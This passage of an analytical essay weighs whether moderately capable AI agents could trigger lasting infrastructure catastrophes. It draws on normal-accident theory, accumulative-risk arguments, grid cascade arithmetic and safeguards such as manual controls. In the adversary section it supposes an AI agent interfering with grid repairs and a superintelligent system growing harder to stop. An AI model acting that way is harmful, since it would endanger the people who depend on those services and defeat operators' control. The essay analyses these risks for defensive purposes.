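Counting near misses adds little by itself. Ten near misses in 70 years, none of which became a catastrophe, would limit the chance of catastrophe per near miss to 26 per cent. Multiplying this by the yearly rate of near misses (10/70) gives a limit of about 3.7 per cent a year, hardly lower than the original one. The count becomes useful when other evidence shows how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe. If realistic drills showed that crews would fail to restart a collapsed grid within weeks only once in 100 attempts, the estimate would fall to about 0.14 per cent a year. A rise in near misses could also be a sign, years before a catastrophe, that the system was changing.

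Heavy tails are a reason not to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible, and the same reasoning can be tried on duration. If a cascade that disrupts power for at least a week happens once in 70 years, and durations follow a power law with an exponent of 1, a cascade lasting at least four weeks would happen once in 280 years, or 0.36 per cent a year. With an exponent of 2, it would happen once in 1,120 years. Nobody has established the exponent for cascades between sectors, and the same power law may not hold for longer outages. These may get harder to end as stored supplies run out, or easier as help arrives from other regions.

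### The case that modest AI is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and the effects cascade. The unexpected interaction comes from complexity, and the cascade comes from tight coupling, where a change in one part affects others before anyone can step in. Because complexity and coupling are properties of the system, a normal accident can happen without a clever person or AI causing it.

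Designers can't foresee every interaction between a system's parts because there are too many. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty on a given day, at least two will be faulty together on about one day in four. Adding one more part, even a safety device, creates 100 more pairs. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that precautions can create new kinds of accident for this reason. An AI agent that a utility installs to watch for faults could do the same.

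Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He didn't regard Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because the people in charge hadn't tried hard to be safe. Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By the same standard, if a company gave an untested AI agent access to both its live system and its backups, and then lost both, that would be a management failure, not a normal accident. The theory supports the claim that an AI system needn't be clever to start a disaster, but many of the AI accidents people worry about would be preventable.

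#### Slow damage before the trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest disturbance causes a collapse from which society can't recover. In cascade terms, the branching ratio rises slowly over years, and people give the final trigger more attention than it deserves.

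Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. If disruptions remove 2 points of a society's resilience a year, out of 100, and it restores a fifth of whatever is missing each year, the loss levels off at 10 points. If it restores only 2 per cent of what is missing, the loss keeps growing towards 100. Kasirzadeh expects society's capacity to correct itself to shrink as impacts build up, but does not measure it and recommends simulations to test the idea.

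The paper's main thought experiment also involves a much larger trigger than the modest disturbance in its thesis. It is set in 2040, when AI systems maintain and improve themselves, and the collapse begins with a coordinated AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which would take great skill. Kasirzadeh cites Buldyrev and colleagues as showing that local failures overload other components, but nodes in their model fail because they lose connections, not because they are overloaded. The accumulative hypothesis may still be right, but neither the scenario nor the citation shows that a modest disturbance would be enough to cause a collapse.

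#### Links between systems that used to be separate

Victor Galaz and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI makes normal accidents more likely by adding complexity and connections. Their paper, which co-author Seth Baum summarises in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, deals mostly with farming, fisheries and forestry. They counted $8.5 billion of investment in AI for these industries between 2007 and 2020 and warned that a few companies could come to do most of the analysis. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, take up Galaz's argument that AI links areas that used to be separate.

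For example, an irrigation agent that pumps water whenever electricity is cheap ties a farm to the power market. If thousands of farms use the same agent, their pumps may all start at once and strain the grid, much like home batteries that switch together. Farming and electricity can become more closely connected this way without anyone deciding to connect them. *AI Agents' Accidental Architects of Chaos* makes a similar argument about well-meaning agents that work together. Investment figures show that such links are spreading, but they don't measure how strong the links are or whether a failure has spread through them.

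### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but call Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate its parts or install interlocks. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, just as shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. For AI, the equivalent safeguards are manual controls and restart plans that work whatever the agent did.

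Their example of deliberate separation is air traffic control. It divides the sky into sectors, restricts how controllers hand planes from one sector to the next, and keeps planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The ground stop of November 2026 supports part of this argument. Controllers kept landing planes, but their centres shared a telecoms network even though the airspace was divided.

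Perrow, too, recommends building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread. The disagreement is about whether anyone will pay for this. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, separated designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of efficiency. Perrow's histories of American industry suggest that owners prefer efficiency and scale. By 1910, for example, mergers had reduced hundreds of railroads to four. Companies that install AI agents to save money face the same choice between efficiency and separation.

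#### Do people learn from each disaster?

Defenders of existing safeguards also point to learning, and the Y2K computer problem is an encouraging example. A later edition of *Normal Accidents* called Y2K the "quintessential" normal accident of its time, according to the publisher, but after years of repair work, 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

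Some researchers have studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seem to run dangerous operations with very few accidents. They credit this safety partly to learning and backup. Dulac and colleagues think this evidence doesn't transfer to more complex systems. The organisations in these studies use stable technology that their staff understand almost completely, and air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years.

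A better comparison for AI may be the Space Shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA hadn't fully resolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off its fuel tank during launch, and every attempt to fix it had failed. AI agents are also hard to understand fully, and companies replace them within months, so a lesson about one version may not apply to the next. But a company can correct software everywhere in a day, which NASA couldn't do with fuel tanks.

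### Does a lasting catastrophe need an adversary?

Another objection is that an adversary, unlike a fallen tree, can watch repairs and undo them. Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive view includes a version of this argument, in which a superintelligent system becomes steadily harder to stop as it gains resources. Someone who accepts that reasoning can agree that moderately capable AI might cause a blackout and still deny that it could keep the power off for weeks.

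An adversary could make a long blackout much more likely. In a hypothetical case where each day's attempt to restart a grid has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that 14 attempts in a row fail is 1 in 16,384. If an adversary cuts the daily chance of success to 5 per cent, the chance of 14 failures rises to 49 per cent.

But repairs can also fail repeatedly for the same reason when no adversary is involved. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the backups share the live system's fault and nobody finds it within two weeks. The chance of 14 failures is then about 1 per cent, roughly 160 times the figure for independent attempts. An agent that kept sending the same wrong command could have this effect without understanding what it was doing.

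Those who think an adversary is necessary can reply that engineers would look for such a fault and turn the agent off. A simple fault is usually easier to find than an adversary, who would try to hide. Microsoft, for example, recovered from its dormant bug within a day. This reply is persuasive when engineers can still operate the system and know which software to suspect. It is less persuasive if they need the faulty software to diagnose the problem, or if the fault has already destroyed equipment that takes months to replace.

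"More capable" is also ambiguous. An agent like Mythos 5, skilled at hacking but unreliable at its job as a whole, might be able to interfere with repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that more limited systems can be hard to control when companies deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. The adversary argument therefore rules out catastrophe from a weak, passive agent more convincingly than from every agent less capable than a human.

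### Could AI make cascades smaller?

Some people expect AI to reduce the danger by spotting trouble early and responding faster than an operator could. The grid simulations in which central control limited blackouts support this view. So does the case of FirstEnergy, whose operators went hours without knowing that their alarms had failed. The usual reply is that AI agents make mistakes, unlike the simulated controllers.

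Both sides could be right, because better control might lower the average damage while making the worst cascades more common. Imagine a grid with a branching ratio of 0.9. An AI controller lowers the ratio to 0.7 in 49 emergencies out of 50, but misreads the fiftieth and raises it to 0.99. With Poisson variation, as before:

| | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per trigger | 10 | 5.3 |
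| Chance of more than 1,000 failures | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |

With these invented figures, the controller nearly halves the average damage but makes the largest cascades about 30 times as likely. A company that judged it by its first few years would probably consider it a success. A controller that made small mistakes at random would do much less harm than one that fails under the heaviest strain. An independent limit on the controller's actions could remove much of the added danger while keeping most of the benefit. A fair test of AI control should therefore concentrate on rare and confusing emergencies, even though they contribute little to average performance.

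### How much of the dispute is about the word "catastrophe"?

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people can check, such as how often different models make the same error, how strongly one sector's failure affects another, and whether crews can restart a grid without their usual computers. If a company tested its recovery plan and failed, that result would stand however people defined their terms.

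Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because they depend on how "catastrophe" is defined. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a hypothetical cascade in July 2028 that starts with a minor bug at an internet company. Other firms' agents automatically set up servers with alternative providers, and the surge in demand spreads the disruption. Days of chaos follow, with hundreds of deaths and trillions of dollars in stock-market losses. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but by the definition used here it is a disaster, because essential services don't stay down for weeks.

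Kasirzadeh requires much more, either human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers, but also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis that covers lesser catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence, and point out that a global disaster may lead to none of them. People live in many places and conditions, so some communities could adapt even if others failed.

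*Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger as a single digital failure whose consequences spread until they are catastrophic. Whether someone regards moderately capable AI as a serious threat can depend on what they count as catastrophic. A person who finds the 2028 scenario plausible may still think it extremely unlikely that the same cause would end civilisation.

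It is easy to mistake evidence that a crisis can spread globally for evidence that it would prevent recovery. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the COVID-19 pandemic quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This is good evidence that a modern crisis can spread globally. But most countries kept their electricity, water and payment systems running throughout, so the pandemic is weak evidence that such a crisis would prevent recovery.
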